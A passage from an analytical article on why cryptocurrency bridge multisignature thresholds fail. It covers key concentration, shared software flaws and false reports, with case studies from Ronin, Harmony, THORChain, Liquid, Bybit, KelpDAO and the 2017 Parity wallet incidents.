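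### Four of five on one company's servers

In response to the theft, Harmony raised the threshold from two approvals to four through the same contract the thief had used. Beosin identifies this change as number 21126 in the contract's sequence of transactions, 20 transactions after the thief's first withdrawal. Two approvals were presumably enough to pass it, since the old threshold still applied. By the same logic, the thief could have used the stolen keys to replace the owners and lock Harmony out of its vault.

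If the five keys were independent and each had a 5% chance of theft, a thief would get four of them about once in 33,000 tries, roughly as rarely as five of Ronin's nine. But if Harmony's team runs all five servers and one break-in can reach them all, a thief needs only that break-in, whether the contract requires two approvals or four.

The higher threshold could still slow a thief down. Breaking into four machines takes longer than breaking into two and gives the defenders more chances to notice. How much longer depends on how separate the machines are, and the company's statement is discouraging on this point. Harmony said the attacker had decrypted "a number of" keys, "including" those used for the theft, which suggests there may have been more than two. A thief with four keys would have met the new threshold too.

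Ducklin had a different objection. He argued that two of the five signers had already proved unreliable, so requiring four still meant requiring only two trustworthy ones. This is right if the stolen keys remained on the contract's list, because a thief who still had them would need only two more. Replacing the stolen keys would answer the objection, but it would not protect against a second break-in that reached all the servers.

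Later thefts show that keys held by one team can be stolen together even when the threshold is higher. Ahmadvand and colleagues describe Force Bridge, which required three of four signatures and lost $3.8 million in June 2025. One company, Magickbase, ran all four validators. In July 2026 thieves took $24 million from AFX Trade's bridge, which required signatures from two-thirds of its seven validators. AFX ran all seven and managed them through one internal system with privileged access to every machine. The thieves used that system to obtain five keys.

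Halborn recommends keeping keys on separate systems with different passphrases. That would limit the damage from one leaked passphrase, but an administrator who can log in to every system, or anyone who takes over that administrator's account, could still reach every key. For four approvals to require four separate break-ins, Harmony would have to give most of the keys to organisations whose systems its staff cannot enter. Otherwise the new threshold may do more to block honest withdrawals than to stop thieves. Two unavailable keys are now enough to halt withdrawals, where it used to take three, and a single outage could make both unavailable if one team hosts all the servers in the same place.

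## Counting the independent parties behind a set of keys

Ronin's contract required five signatures and Harmony's required two, yet in both cases deceiving one employee seems to have been enough. A contract's threshold is a number of keys, but a thief has to get past the people and machines that can use those keys, and there may be far fewer of them. The effective threshold is the smallest number of independent parties whose compromise gives an attacker the m keys the contract requires. Parties are independent if breaking into one makes it no easier to break into another.

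### From a list of keys to a list of parties

To find the effective threshold, write down next to each key every party that can get a signature out of it without anyone else's help. The owner is the obvious one. Others may include a company that the owner has allowed to request signatures, an administrator who can log in to the machine, whoever controls the cloud account that stores the key, a supplier whose updates the machine installs automatically, and anyone with a backup copy. Then look for the smallest group of parties that can use at least m keys between them. If A(k) is the set of parties listed for key k, and Q is a set of parties that an attacker has compromised, the effective threshold is

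$$t = \min\{\, |Q| : \text{at least } m \text{ keys } k \text{ have } A(k) \cap Q \neq \varnothing \,\}$$

Here |Q| is the number of parties in Q, and the condition after the colon means that at least m keys each have at least one party in Q on their list. With nine keys, a reader can do the search by hand.

Ahmadvand and colleagues use a similar model to simulate past bridge thefts. Their model gives each key exactly one owner, which works when a post-mortem has identified whose compromise exposed that key. For a bridge that nobody has robbed yet, it is safer to list several parties per key.

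Some contracts assign weights to signatures, and the group must then reach the required total weight. A party that can replace the keyholders or the contract's code does not need m keys. If one key controls upgrades to the contract, the effective threshold is one, however many signatures a withdrawal requires.

At Ronin, Sky Mavis is listed for the four keys it ran. The Axie DAO is listed for a fifth, and Sky Mavis is listed for that key too because of the leftover permission. Sky Mavis alone therefore covers five keys, so the effective threshold was one party. The table compares this with other arrangements of the same nine keys, assuming that the remaining four had separate operators and that each party has an independent 5% chance of compromise.

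| Arrangement of Ronin's nine keys | Signatures required | Effective threshold | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate owners | 5 | 5 | 0.003% |
| Four keys at Sky Mavis, permission revoked | 5 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Four keys at Sky Mavis, permission open | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| Four keys at Sky Mavis, permission open | 8 | 4 | 0.002% |

A depositor who read only the contract might have expected the protection described in the first row, but Ronin's customers had only that in the third. According to the last row, the threshold of eight that Sky Mavis adopted after the theft would have restored the missing protection even if nobody had revoked the permission.

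The chance of theft depends on the effective threshold and also on how many combinations of parties can meet it. With the permission revoked, the effective threshold would have been two, but only five pairs of parties could have met it, each made up of Sky Mavis and one other operator. A 2-of-9 arrangement with nine separate owners also has an effective threshold of two, but any of 36 pairs can meet it, and the chance of theft is 7.1%.

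Finding another party with access can lower the effective threshold but never raise it, so an estimate based on an incomplete list of who has access may be too high. Someone who knew that Sky Mavis ran four validators but didn't know about the allowlist would have put Ronin's effective threshold at two instead of one.

It is harder to know where the list should end. If every validator rents its servers from Amazon, Amazon could in principle reach all of them, so the effective threshold is one. That count may be correct, but it isn't very useful, because most thieves would find it much easier to deceive an engineer at a start-up than to take over Amazon. It is sensible to say which parties a count includes, for example "five if you trust Amazon, otherwise one".

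Hidden key concentration means that the effective threshold is lower than the stated one and outsiders cannot tell. Ronin had it, and Harmony probably did too, though Harmony's stated threshold was already low.

### Four things that validators can share

To assess independence, Ahmadvand and colleagues' rating scheme includes a question about whether a bridge's validators share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or client software.

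Validators share an organisation when one company employs the people who run them. A single deceived employee or dishonest manager may then have access to several keys.

Different owners who keep their keys in one cloud account are not independent, because whoever controls the account can use all the keys. Multichain, a bridge that lost $126 million in 2023, had all its signing machines in one person's account.

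An upstream provider supplies something validators rely on, such as data about events on the other blockchain. A thief who corrupts that data doesn't need to steal a key, because an honest validator will sign a false report based on it, as one did at KelpDAO in April 2026.

Client software is the program a validator runs to read a blockchain and check what happened on it. If all the validators run the same program, one bug can mislead them all. This happened in September 2026 at Liquid, a network that holds bitcoin in a vault with 15 signers, 11 of whom must approve each withdrawal. Narula (2026), writing the day after the news broke, explains that a bug let someone create counterfeit tokens, which the signers' software accepted as real. The signers released roughly 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, although nobody had stolen any keys. Narula thinks even 100,000 signers would not have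 helped much. Some machines were running older versions without the bug, though, and Liquid's ledger split in two at the fraudulent block.

Liquid shows a limit of the effective threshold, which may have been as high as 11 there. The threshold measures how hard it is to capture keys, and even a high one does not stop a thief who can get honest keyholders to sign.

A bridge scores five out of five on this question only if its validators differ in all four respects. It scores three if most validators are independent even in the respect where they overlap most, two if most are the same in one respect, and one if most are the same in two or more. It also scores two if nobody can establish who the operators are. Different addresses in the contract do not count as evidence of independence, because one person can create any number of them.

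### Shibarium and AFX Trade

Shibarium is the blockchain of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency project. On 12 September 2025 a thief used signatures from ten of its twelve validators to withdraw money from the bridge that connects it to Ethereum. Ahmadvand and colleagues report that the keys for all ten signatures were in one account with Amazon's key management service.

The project's own *Shibarium Bridge Security Update* (Shiba Inu, 2025) broadly agrees but does not say that the keys were in a single account. It says they were mainly in Amazon's cloud service and that staff occasionally used them on developers' machines. Eight days after the theft, the project still did not know how the keys had leaked. It suspected a developer's machine, the cloud service, a move from Amazon's cloud to Google's, or tampered third-party software. Any of these could have exposed many keys at once.

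Ten keys were still not enough for the thief, because Shibarium weighs each validator's vote by how much of a token called BONE people have staked with it, and approval takes more than two-thirds of the total. Bitcoinist's *Shiba Inu Team Issues Explosive Update On Shibarium Bridge Exploit* quotes the project as saying that the thief used a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction, to acquire 4.6 million BONE. The thief assigned these to one validator, which raised the voting power to the required level. A list of everyone with access to the keys would have given an effective threshold of one or two by number of keys, but it would not have shown that part of the vote could be bought.

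The project had put its own validators behind a private network because it thought this was safer, and now says "that judgment was wrong". Many outside applicants had refused to identify themselves, so the alternative was to rely on strangers. Anyone choosing keyholders faces this difficulty, since the people an operator knows best are often its own staff. The loss was small for a bridge theft. Ahmadvand and colleagues put it at $2.4 million, and The Block's *Shiba Inu's Shibarium preps bridge restart and plans user refunds* (2025) puts it at $4 million.

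AFX Trade, a futures exchange, is a simpler case because the thieves reached five of its seven validator keys through one internal system. Halborn reports that those keys carried 7,142 of 10,000 voting units, and a withdrawal needed 6,667. Anyone who controlled that system could therefore withdraw from the vault, so the effective threshold was one, and it would still have been one if AFX had required all seven signatures.

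AFX had announced an outside audit of the bridge 49 days earlier, according to Rekt's *AFX Trade*. The audit covered the contract but not the validators' machines.

### Force Bridge, Poly Network and Humanity Protocol

Force Bridge connected the Nervos blockchain to Ethereum and BNB Chain. *Force Bridge Incident*, a root-cause analysis posted on the Nervos community's forum, traces the 2025 theft from the bridge to a software update containing malicious code. In mid-April an automated script installed the update on validators' machines, and the malicious code sent an outside server three private keys, exactly as many as the bridge required.

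A second update removed the code on 25 April, but the keys had already leaked, and the thief used them about five weeks later. *Explained* (Behnke, 2025) dates the theft to the day after the operator, Magickbase, announced that it would close the bridge.

*Force Bridge User Compensation Plan Announcement* describes the suspect as a Magickbase keyholder who acted alone and was under police investigation in China. Requiring three signatures is supposed to stop a dishonest keyholder, who has only one key, but it failed at Force Bridge because the same update reached several keyholders' machines. A list of parties for this bridge should therefore have included, next to every key, anyone who could publish an update.

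Thieves took $4.4 million from Poly Network in July 2023. Ahmadvand and colleagues say the keys for an entire quorum came from one build environment, the system where programmers assemble software before installing it elsewhere. Again the effective threshold was one, however many signatures the contract required. The network's $611 million loss two years earlier was a different kind of failure, caused by a flaw in its code.

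Humanity Protocol lost an estimated $36 million in June 2026 after a thief obtained bridge keys that were backed up on one developer's machine. According to the project's forensic report, summarised in The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine*, the machine held copies of seven private keys, including three of the six that jointly controlled the Ethereum side of the bridge. Three keys met the threshold, so the thief used them to take over the right to upgrade the bridge, installed a malicious version and emptied it. Backups protect against losing a key, but storing copies of enough keys in one place lets a thief meet the threshold by compromising that place alone.

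### What 72 bridge hacks have in common

These cases could be unusual, so we need to know how often thieves capture keys this way. The broadest count is Ahmadvand and colleagues' catalogue of 72 hacks and $3.52 billion in losses. AI agents gathered reports from hack databases and security firms, searched again for cases they had missed, and rechecked causes and amounts against the original sources. The researchers then verified every entry. Seven of the 72 entries are flaws or attempted attacks in which nobody lost money.

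The table separates faulty code from failures of the set-up, meaning the people, settings, keys and outside services on which a bridge relies.

| What failed | Incidents | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers captured enough signers' keys | 11 | $1,095 million |
| Signers accepted a false report | 7 | $318 million |
| Attackers stole or misused a key with special powers over the bridge | 10 | $176 million |
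| Attackers hijacked the bridge's website | 1 | $0.2 million |
| Faulty code | 43 | $1,933 million |

The first four rows cover the 29 set-up failures. Ronin accounts for half of the money lost to captured quorums. Ahmadvand and colleagues blame eight of the 11 captured-quorum cases on signers who were not independent. Those eight lost about $983 million, of which $282 million is uncertain because it is unclear exactly how signing worked at Mixin, and Orbit's operator denies that anyone stole its validators' keys. In two of the other three cases, QANX and Garden Finance, a single key was enough, so there was no real quorum.

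Since 2023, set-up failures have caused 88% of reported losses but only 20 of the 45 incidents. In 2021 and 2022 they caused about 29% of losses. Five thefts, at KelpDAO, Mixin, Multichain, HECO and Orbit, account for about 92% of the losses from set-up failures since 2023. The 88% share falls to 82% without KelpDAO. It would fall to about two-thirds if the catalogue, which ends in July 2026, also included the Liquid bug, although the people who took 4,000 bitcoin there soon returned 3,400. Because one large incident can change the share this much, 88% is a poor guide to the next few years.

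Ahmadvand and colleagues also find that every set-up failure since 2023 is of a kind already seen by 2022. They distinguish only four kinds, so this repetition is not very surprising. Still, nothing in the catalogue suggests that operators have stopped making the mistake that led to the theft of Ronin's deposits.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

For each of the 29 set-up failures, Ahmadvand and colleagues checked whether the weakness that led to the loss was visible in the contracts before the attack. They report that it was visible in 21 cases, which account for $1,339 million of the $1,589 million lost. In the other eight, the weakness was off the blockchain. Five of those bridges had relay software that accepted fake events, and one had a vulnerable website. At the remaining two, Mixin and AFX Trade, one operator held the signing keys in one place.

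The figure of 21 looks too high in the cases involving shared keys. It includes Ronin, Multichain, Poly Network and Shibarium, and for all four the researchers cite as evidence a document published after the theft. No contract could have recorded, for example, that Poly's keys had passed through the same build environment.

Ahmadvand and colleagues cite a reading of the contract for 11 of the 21. Those 11 lost about $411 million. Ten had a weakness that anyone could have looked up, either a low threshold like Harmony's or a single key with too much power. The other was Force Bridge, where the reading confirms that three signatures were required but could not show that one company ran all four validators. Key concentration that the ledger does not show led to larger losses than the weaknesses anyone could have looked up.

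### A second count, and what neither can settle

Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026), in *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, sorted 48 attacks between January 2022 and August 2026 by the assumption the attacker broke. In 13 of them, the attackers used genuine credentials they had stolen, usually private keys. This was the only kind of attack that occurred every year. Those 13 attacks cost $1,072 million, or 40% of total losses, and their median loss was $10.7 million, compared with $4.25 million for all 48.

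The total is close to the catalogue's $1,095 million for captured quorums, but partly by coincidence. Samiha and colleagues include thefts made with stolen administrators' keys and value the Ronin theft at $625 million instead of $540 million. They must have left out the $200 million Mixin theft, because their 2023 total is only $213 million and Multichain accounts for $126 million of that.

The study also classifies Shibarium under manipulated stakes and Force Bridge under hijacked infrastructure, while the catalogue counts both as captured quorums. Either choice is defensible. Shibarium's thief needed both the keys and the borrowed votes, and a system that allows one label per theft can record only one of them. One author assigned the labels and a second checked them, so the study has no measure of how often two people labelling independently would agree.

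Stolen credentials account for 40% of the losses in this study, but 22% if Ronin is excluded. The more robust finding is that such thefts are a minority of attacks but tend to be large. The median loss from a captured quorum in the catalogue was $24 million.

Both studies include only robbed bridges, so they cannot show whether shared control makes theft more likely. Suppose that at three-quarters of all bridges, a single company runs most of the validators. We would then expect to find shared control in about eight of 11 robbed bridges even if it had no effect on theft. The argument that shared control makes theft more likely rests on the individual thefts, in which one break-in demonstrably yielded several keys, and on the arithmetic. Without data on bridges that were not robbed, nobody can say how much a bridge's chance of being robbed rises when its rating falls.

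Ahmadvand and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that they tested their rating scheme on the same hacks they used to build it. The scheme finds a fatal weakness in 28 of the 29 set-up failures, but this overlap made such a result almost inevitable. Thefts after its publication will be a fairer test. The catalogue also leans towards large, well-publicised thefts, yet it omits Humanity Protocol, which lost more than AFX Trade.

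The three researchers tested their tools on 37 tokens listed on the blockchain that their employer, the Monad Foundation, supports. The foundation has an interest in people trusting those tokens and using its ratings. That is a reason to be cautious about the scheme's merits, but it is hard to see how this interest would distort a count of thefts on other blockchains. Samiha and colleagues, university researchers who declare no conflict of interest, also find that stolen keys are among the costliest problems.

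### How operators keep their keys

When Ahmadvand and colleagues sent their ratings of the 37 tokens to the teams responsible, the teams most often objected to the ratings of accounts that appeared to depend on a single key. They said that several people controlled the key through an arrangement off the blockchain. The researchers could not confirm this, so they kept the low marks and added a caution. Counting addresses on the ledger can understate or overstate the number of independent parties. A careful group of keyholders may share one address, while nine addresses may belong to one company or to nine companies that use the same cloud account.

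Outsiders therefore depend on what operators tell them, and an operator has a reason to present its validators as independent. Shiba Inu admits it should have labelled its internal validators more clearly on its website. Ahmadvand and colleagues want operators to publish evidence of how they hold their keys, but leave the question of how to prove it for future work. An inspector could visit the validators, check who employs the staff and ask who can log in to each machine, but the findings would hold only until somebody changed a setting or copied a key.

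An honest operator may not know either. According to Humanity Protocol's report, the seven keys ended up on the developer's machine by accident during the network's launch, about a year before the theft.

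## Flaws and false information that reach all keyholders at once

Keyholders can fail together even if they are separate organisations that share no staff, servers or passwords. A flaw in a program they all run can expose all their keys, and a false report from a source they all use can lead them all to sign. The effective threshold does not measure this risk, because the attacker may not have to capture any keyholder.

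### THORChain: how one member rebuilt the key

THORChain is a network for swapping one blockchain's coins for another's. In May 2026 it held its money in five vaults, each with a single signing key whose shares were held by a group of validators. Anyone could become a validator by depositing hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to THORChain's first report on the theft, a newcomer joined on 13 May and emptied one vault two days later, taking about $10.7 million. Peterson (2026) asked how one validator could do this in a network of more than 100.

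The answer lies in the way validators combine their shares. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a type of signature called ECDSA, and to produce one jointly, the holders must multiply secret numbers that belong to different people. Suppose one validator holds a and another holds b. They need two new numbers, one each, that add up to ab. THORChain's software used Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The holder of a encrypts it and sends it over. The holder of b multiplies it by b and adds a random number r, all without decrypting anything, and sends back the result. The holder of a decrypts this to get ab + r, and the holder of b keeps −r. Then

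$$(ab + r) + (-r) = ab$$

and neither has learned the other's number, provided both followed the rules.

THORChain's signing software came from a library written at Binance, and THORChain's second report describes three places where the library failed to enforce the rules. First, every validator publishes a Paillier key, a large number that should be the product of two large primes. The library ruled out only a few tiny factors, so the newcomer could publish a product of many small primes. Second, the holder of a has to prove that the encrypted number is within certain bounds. The library checked the two halves of this proof separately, so the newcomer could pass while encrypting a number designed to exploit the bad key. Third, the holder of b has to prove that they did the calculation correctly, using a random number to hide a sensitive value. The library drew the random number from too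 small a range, so each proof leaked a little of the value.

Researchers had described the danger of badly built Paillier keys in 2023. Such a key can leak the remainders left when another validator's share is divided by small primes, one prime at a time. If a share is a number below 105, for example, and a thief learns that it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7, it must be 52. Real shares are far larger, so recovering one takes more primes. With the bad key alone, a thief learns a remainder about once in 131,000 signing sessions, and would have less than a 1% chance of learning even one in 864 sessions. The newcomer needed only those 864 sessions to succeed because the other two flaws removed the element of chance.

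The newcomer deliberately made all 864 sessions fail over two and a half days. Validators often fail for innocent reasons, so the network imposed a small penalty each time and continued. Nobody was counting failures per validator, which would have shown that the newcomer was causing far more than its share.

Before signing a payment, each validator simulates it and refuses to sign if it would leave the vault short. The newcomer had the whole key and signed alone, so the simulation never ran. A second check detected the theft within minutes, too late to stop it.

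A higher threshold would have added little protection. The same trick worked on every honest validator, so doubling the number of shares needed would at best have doubled the number of failed sessions and extended the work from two and a half days to five. That delay would have helped only if the validators had replaced their shares or somebody had become suspicious in the meantime.

The library's maintainers had already fixed all three flaws, two in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was still running an older copy. THORChain stresses how much expertise the attack required, and nobody seems to have published the combination of flaws before. Its security team had looked at the weaknesses and judged each harmless on its own. It had also hired a firm to replace the whole scheme by the first half of 2026, and preferred to wait. Waiting was defensible, but it left every validator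 exposed to the same mistake. As THORChain's report also argues, there is no quick way to tell how many primes somebody has multiplied together, but newer versions of the library avoid this problem by making the key's owner prove that the key is well formed.

The flaw could not affect coins such as Solana's, which use a different type of signature. The other four vaults had their own keys, so robbing each would have required another validator and another deposit. THORChain initially withheld the technical details so that it could warn other projects using the same cryptography. The security firm zkSecurity says in *Announcing mpcsec.org*, which introduces a public guide to such mistakes, that schemes that are sound in theory often go wrong when programmers implement them, and that the same errors keep recurring.

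### Chainflip: 100 of 150 shares

Chainflip, another service for swapping coins between blockchains, had a much stronger arrangement on paper. 100 of its 150 validators had to take part in each signature, and it replaced the key every three days. White reported on 21 November 2026 that a thief had nevertheless taken about $12 million with a transaction signed by the service's own key.

If each share had an independent 5% chance of theft, the probability of losing 100 of them would be less than one in 10⁹⁰, so something must have connected the shares. It could have been a flaw in the signing software, a machine on which the shares came together, or one operator behind many of the validators. Chainflip said it had "identified the mechanism of key exposure" and blocked it, but it had not published the mechanism when White wrote. The resemblance to THORChain doesn't show that Chainflip had the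 same flaw.

Without knowing the cause, outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold of 120 would have stopped the thief. It might have if the thief captured just over 100 shares, but not if the software exposed the whole key.

### Liquid: honest signers and counterfeit coins

On 6 September 2026, Liquid's signers accepted counterfeit L-BTC, the tokens that represent bitcoin on that network, although they had lost no keys. *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026) describes the signers' precautions. Each signer was a company that kept its key in a specialised hardware device. The device would pay only the federation itself or an address on an approved list, and changing the list took three days. The signers also checked that the customer had destroyed the right amount of L-BTC.

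The withdrawal passed every check. The attacker sent the L-BTC to SideSwap, an approved service that makes withdrawals for the public, and SideSwap destroyed the tokens as the rules required. The devices could not detect that these tokens should never have existed. The signers relied on Elements, the program that maintains Liquid's ledger, to detect that. According to TRM Labs, the payout came 36 minutes after the tokens were created.

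Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so Elements can check only that total inputs equal total outputs. With that check alone, someone could create money by using a negative output. In Narula's example, a person spends 10 units, creates one output of 4,010 and another of −4,000, and abandons the negative one. To prevent this, each output must carry a range proof, which shows, without revealing the amount, that it is not negative.

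Checking range proofs is slow, so Elements kept a record of those that had already passed. It identified each entry by joining four values (the proof, the hidden amount, the type of asset and the conditions for spending it) and computing a short fingerprint. But it didn't mark where one value ended and the next began, so different values could produce the same fingerprint, just as 12 and 345 form the same string as 123 and 45.

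CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* reconstructs the attack from the raw transactions. The attacker first created a valid output whose spending conditions hid parts of the planned counterfeit. The counterfeit output's proof was 68 bytes too long, and the extra bytes made both outputs produce the same 4,301-byte string. When Elements looked up the counterfeit, it found the entry for the valid output and skipped the check.

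CertiK could not find the last transaction needed to put that entry into the signers' records, so the explanation is missing one step. The rest fits well with Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*, which found that the attacker had placed 68 copies of one range proof on Liquid over 14 hours. It also fits the repair that Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, released on 9 September, a new version of Elements that records the length of each value before joining the values.

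The version of Elements that the signers were running is less certain. The official release dated from April and identified entries by only two values, the proof and the hidden amount. In August a Blockstream engineer wrote a change that added the other two values, to close a different gap. CertiK shows that the attacker's outputs match under the new four-value method but not under the old one. The signers were therefore probably running code that contained the August change, although it was not yet in an official release and nobody has published what each signer ran. According to Bitquery's timeline, everyone was using the April release, but this is hard to reconcile with Bitquery's own explanation of the bug, which involves four values.

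So the most likely cause is an attempted fix that introduced a worse flaw. Liquid's signers were probably harmed by running new code, unlike THORChain's validators, who were harmed by running old code. Updating promptly is still sensible, but if every keyholder installs the same update at once, a mistake in it reaches all of them.

Raising the threshold from 11 to 15 would not have helped if all 15 signers ran the faulty version, but it might have helped if a few did not. Five signers with different software could have blocked the payment when 11 approvals were required, and one could have blocked it if all 15 had been required.

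Thirty-five minutes before the payout, the public website mempool.space, which keeps its own copy of Liquid's ledger, rejected the block containing the counterfeit. This may have been because its software was older or because its records lacked the attacker's entry. The rejection did not affect the payment because mempool.space was not one of the 15 signers. Its audit could not show the extra tokens because Liquid hides amounts. The audit detected only that bitcoin had left, and it posted an alert five and a half hours after the payout.

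The attackers called themselves white hats, meaning hackers who break into systems to expose flaws. They returned most of the bitcoin the next day but kept 598.5, worth about $47 million. CertiK calls this a bounty, but Bitquery found no public sign that Blockstream had agreed to it. On 18 September customers still could not withdraw their bitcoin, according to Narula.

### Bybit: a screen that showed the wrong transaction

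In the largest theft of this kind, the signers approved an order without seeing its actual contents. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of ether in a multisignature contract. On 21 February 2025, its staff used the website of Safe, the company behind the contract's software, to prepare what was meant to be a routine transfer and collect approvals for it.

Hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered Safe's website so that it behaved differently for Bybit. It displayed the transfer the signers expected but sent their signing devices an order to replace the contract's code with the thieves' own. The devices showed this order as coded data that few people could have read. Enough signers approved it, the contract accepted their valid signatures, and the thieves took about $1.5 billion.

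Bybit's signers held separate keys, and nobody stole any of them. Their signing devices never release a key, but that protects only against copying. A signer who can't read what the device is about to sign has to trust another machine's screen, and all of the signers were looking at the same website.

With a higher threshold, more signers would have relied on that website. An extra signer could have stopped the theft only by checking the order some other way. That would have helped, since a single refusal can be enough if nobody else is available to sign. But the benefit comes from the independent check, which one of the existing signers could have made.

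### KelpDAO: one verifier and a false report

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and moved it between blockchains over a bridge built with LayerZero's software. The software lets each project choose how many verifiers must confirm that an event happened on the other blockchain, and KelpDAO's bridge required only one. On 18 April 2026, that verifier confirmed an event that had not happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth $292 million, in a single transaction.

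Ahmadvand and colleagues, citing LayerZero's report, say that the attacker fed the verifier false data through the servers it used to read the other blockchain. Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software mathematically, instead says that the attacker compromised the verifier and describes the money as sitting "behind a single key". The two accounts call for different remedies, because better protection for the key would do nothing against false data. LayerZero's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific about how the attack worked.

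KelpDAO is the only case here in which a higher threshold would clearly have been worth having. With two verifiers, the attacker would have had to deceive both. But the second verifier would have needed its own source of data, because verifiers that read the blockchain through the same servers will all confirm the same false event, however many there are. The setting was public, so anyone could have seen before the theft that one approval was enough, but it would have been harder to see where the verifier got its data.

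Ahmadvand and colleagues' catalogue lists seven cases in which signers accepted a false report, three in 2021 and four in the first seven months of 2026. KelpDAO accounts for 92% of the money lost, so the total is a poor guide to the typical loss. The four-year gap suggests that a weakness can persist for years without being exploited.

### Different tools for different keyholders

The natural remedy is to give keyholders different software, hardware and sources of data, so that one flaw or false report reaches only some of them. How well this works depends on how many keyholders share each tool. Suppose 15 signers, 11 of whom must approve, divide as evenly as possible among several programs. Each program has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets a false payment through, and a separate 5% chance of crashing, which prevents everyone who uses it from signing.

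| Programs in use | Flawed programs needed for a false payment | Chance of a false payment | Crashed programs that stop all payments | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25% | 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05% | 2 | 1.4% |

With two or three programs, a false payment is much less likely than with one, but a stoppage is more likely, because a crash in any of them leaves fewer than 11 signers. It takes four programs to make both less likely than with one, and somebody then has to write, check and update all four.

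These figures also assume that different programs have unrelated flaws. Programmers who work from the same description may well misunderstand the same difficult passage, and separate programs often use the same library. The true benefit is therefore smaller than the table shows, though nobody knows by how much.

Different programs can also give conflicting results when neither has crashed. Bitcoin Optech (2024) describes a case in btcd, an alternative to Bitcoin's original software. Bitcoin applies certain waiting periods only to transactions with a version number of 2 or higher. The original software allows negative version numbers but converts them to positive numbers before applying this rule, so −1 becomes a huge number and the waiting period applies. A program that leaves out the conversion treats −1 as less than 2 and ignores the waiting period, so the two programs can differ on whether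 a payment is valid. At Liquid, where 11 signers must also approve every new block, such a conflict could stop the network if it split the 15 signers ten to five.

Ethereum deliberately takes on this extra work. Several teams write independent programs for it, and each upgrade has to work in all of them. According to Softstack's *June 2026 Protocol Engineering Recap*, a test network for that year's upgrade started with two programs for executing transactions and four for reaching agreement on the ledger. In June, developers had moved on from choosing features to making the programs work together, and were discussing bugs in how the programs matched each other's data. Ethereum has many developers who can do this, but a group of 15 keyholders might struggle to pay for even a second program.

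In 2020, a payment at Liquid waited so long in a queue that, for about an hour, the holders of an emergency key could have taken about $8 million with two of three signatures. One company had designed both the signers' hardware devices and their main systems, but Blockstream told CoinDesk that the two were using inconsistent waiting periods. Nobody took the money, but the episode shows that an additional safeguard can briefly lower the threshold it was meant to support.

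Diversity is harder still when the keyholders have shares of one key. They must carry out one calculation together, so their programs must exchange exactly the same messages, and any weakness in the method will affect all of them. THORChain is considering requiring each vault to have two signatures from two complete keys, with each key split by a different method. A thief would then have to break both methods, but if either method stopped working, the vault would be stuck, much as in the two-program row of the table.

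An easier approach is to keep the common program and give some keyholders an independent check. At Bybit, a signer with a second program that decoded the order into plain language could have refused to sign. This program only has to read one order correctly, so it is far simpler than a second version of Elements. It can still be wrong and delay a legitimate payment until somebody works out which program is right. It also doesn't help against a flaw like THORChain's, where the thief no longer needed anyone's approval.

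It is also fairly easy to use separate sources of data, since a verifier can query more than one server and compare the answers. If one server is slow or doesn't respond, a verifier that waits for it will delay honest withdrawals, but one that carries on with the remaining answer can be deceived by an attacker who disables the honest server and corrupts the other. Ahmadvand and colleagues give a bridge their lowest score if its signers either rely on a single data provider or keep signing after a check has failed.

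## The Parity freeze of 2017: every key intact and the funds unreachable

In November 2017, the owners of 587 Ethereum wallets lost access to 513,774 ether although they still had all their keys. The wallets were multisignature contracts that all relied on one shared program to count approvals and make payments, and a stranger deleted that program. Parity Technologies, the company behind the wallets, had published the program less than four months earlier to fix a flaw that had just let a thief take 153,037 ether.

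### One library for every wallet

Ethereum charges a fee to store a contract's code, and a multisignature wallet needs a lot of code to record proposals, count approvals, replace owners and enforce a daily spending limit. As Qureshi explains, a programmer can save money by publishing the common code once, in a contract known as a library, and having other contracts call it.

Each Parity wallet was a thin contract that held the customer's money, the list of owners and the approval threshold, but hardly any code. It accepted deposits itself and passed almost every other request to the library using delegatecall, an Ethereum instruction that runs one contract's code on another contract's records. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) compares the effect to pasting the library's code into the wallet. When an owner approved a payment, the library's code looked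 for that owner in the wallet's list and recorded the approval in the wallet's records. Once there were enough approvals, it sent the money from the wallet's balance.

Destefanis, Bracciali and colleagues, in *Smart Contracts Vulnerabilities*, note that every wallet contained the library's address as a constant. Nobody can edit a contract's code after its creation, so although owners could replace a keyholder or raise the threshold, they could never switch to another library. One copy of the library served all the wallets created after 20 July 2017, according to the law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017). Sharing the library made wallets cheaper, but keeping their keys apart could not protect owners from a fault in that one contract.

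### The July theft

When someone created a wallet, the library's set-up function, initWallet, recorded the owners' addresses and the threshold in the wallet. Parity meant this function to run only once per wallet, but it did not check whether it had already run. The wallet also forwarded any request it had no function to handle to the library, no matter who sent it.

On 19 July 2017 a thief used this gap to rob three wallets, sending two transactions to each. Palladino (2017) described the attack that day for the security company OpenZeppelin. The first transaction reran the set-up function, making the thief the only owner and lowering the threshold to one. The second, which now needed only the thief's approval, paid out the wallet's balance.

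The wallets belonged to three projects that had raised money by selling tokens: Edgeless Casino, Swarm City and æternity. Together they lost 153,037 ether, worth just over $30 million. Hacking Distributed calculated that taking 26,793 ether from one of the wallets cost the thief about 60 cents in fees. The thief did not need to steal a key or deceive a keyholder, so the effective threshold was zero signatures, even for a wallet that required all ten of its ten keyholders to sign.

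Many other wallets had the same flaw. A group of volunteers drained them before anyone else could, moving about 377,105 ether and $78 million in other tokens to a safe address. They promised to return everything in new wallets with the same settings.

The vulnerable code had been public since December 2016. According to Hacking Distributed, ordinary testing might not have caught the problem, because each function did its job correctly. The mistake was that outsiders could call a function that should have run only when a wallet was created.

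### A library without an owner

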